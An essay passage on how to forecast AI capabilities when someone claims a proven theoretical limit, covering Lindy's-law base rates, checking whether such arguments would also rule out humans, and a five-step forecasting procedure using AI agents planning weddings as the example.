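When a limit has been proved, most of the uncertainty is about whether the theorem applies to the systems people will be using by the forecast date. If it does, the probability of the outcome it rules out is zero. Suppose a forecaster would otherwise give that outcome a 50% chance. A 20% chance that the theorem applies lowers the forecast to 40%, and a 90% chance lowers it to 5%. Even if the proof is certain, the chance that the theorem applies depends on what engineers will build.

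A limit on language models may also be weak evidence of when other kinds of AI will arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes this point with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that puts the chance of a new breakthrough within t years at t/(T + t), where T is the number of years since the last one. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years. For something as important as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

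This method is very rough, and its result depends on which inventions count. If the reasoning models of 2024 are an equally important breakthrough, the 25% chance is reached within eight months. Still, anyone who concludes from "language models can't do this" that "AI won't do this for decades" needs a separate argument about how long the next invention will take.

### Would the argument also rule out people?

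If an argument implies that people can't do something they do every day, at least one of its assumptions must be wrong or apply only to machines. Either way, the person making the argument has more to explain.

LeCun's formula for multiplying errors fails this test in its simple form. If mistakes were permanent, as the formula assumes, a novelist who made one per 1,000 words would have less than one chance in 10⁴³ of finishing a 100,000-word book without any. Novelists reread and revise, which the formula leaves out for both people and machines. The limit on a single pass has a similar problem. Few people could hear 1,000 swaps of five cups and name the right cup without keeping track along the way, but anyone can do it with a pencil.

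Children learn human-like behaviour, which is a problem for the proof that such behaviour is too hard to learn from data. Defenders of the proof could fairly reply that evolution gave children a head start, but they would then have to show that engineers can't give a machine a comparable one, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

The test has limits. Brains probably don't learn by gradient descent, as Skalse pointed out, so an objection specific to gradient descent could hold for networks without applying to people. An argument can also pass the test and still be wrong for some other reason. If a theorem restricts people and machines equally, as Turing's does, it gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people.

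### A procedure, with a wedding as the example

Extending the trend beat most individual forecasters in the tournament, so the trend is a good starting point for a forecast. An argument that AI will hit a theoretical limit is then a reason to move away from the trend. One such argument is that AI agents won't be able to organise large weddings because their errors will accumulate.

1. Restate the theorem with its assumptions. LeCun's formula assumes independent errors that nobody repairs. Whether wedding planning is like this is a separate question.

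2. Put the five checks. The formula did badly on long calculations, where models can find and fix their mistakes. Some mistakes in planning a wedding are harder to fix, such as a deposit paid to the wrong venue, and no program can check a seating plan for family quarrels. The argument is therefore stronger here than in mathematics, but it still assumes that agents and their tools won't improve.

3. Compare the task with what people do. Human planners also make mistakes, and most weddings go ahead. The argument needs a reason why agents would catch fewer of their mistakes than people do.

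4. Name a measurement that would count against the argument. Carlini advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit in advance to a specific line that would change their mind if a model crossed it. Researchers could have agents organise events for 20, 50 and 100 guests and count the serious mistakes that nobody caught in time. If larger events had hardly more of them than small ones, the argument would lose most of its force.

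5. Give a probability and a date. An example is "By December 31, 2028, an AI agent will have organised at least ten weddings for 100 or more guests, without a person correcting its work." Suppose the trend suggests 70%, and the forecaster thinks an argument this good is half as likely to turn up if the event is coming as if it isn't. The odds fall from 2.33 to 1.17, and the forecast becomes 54%.
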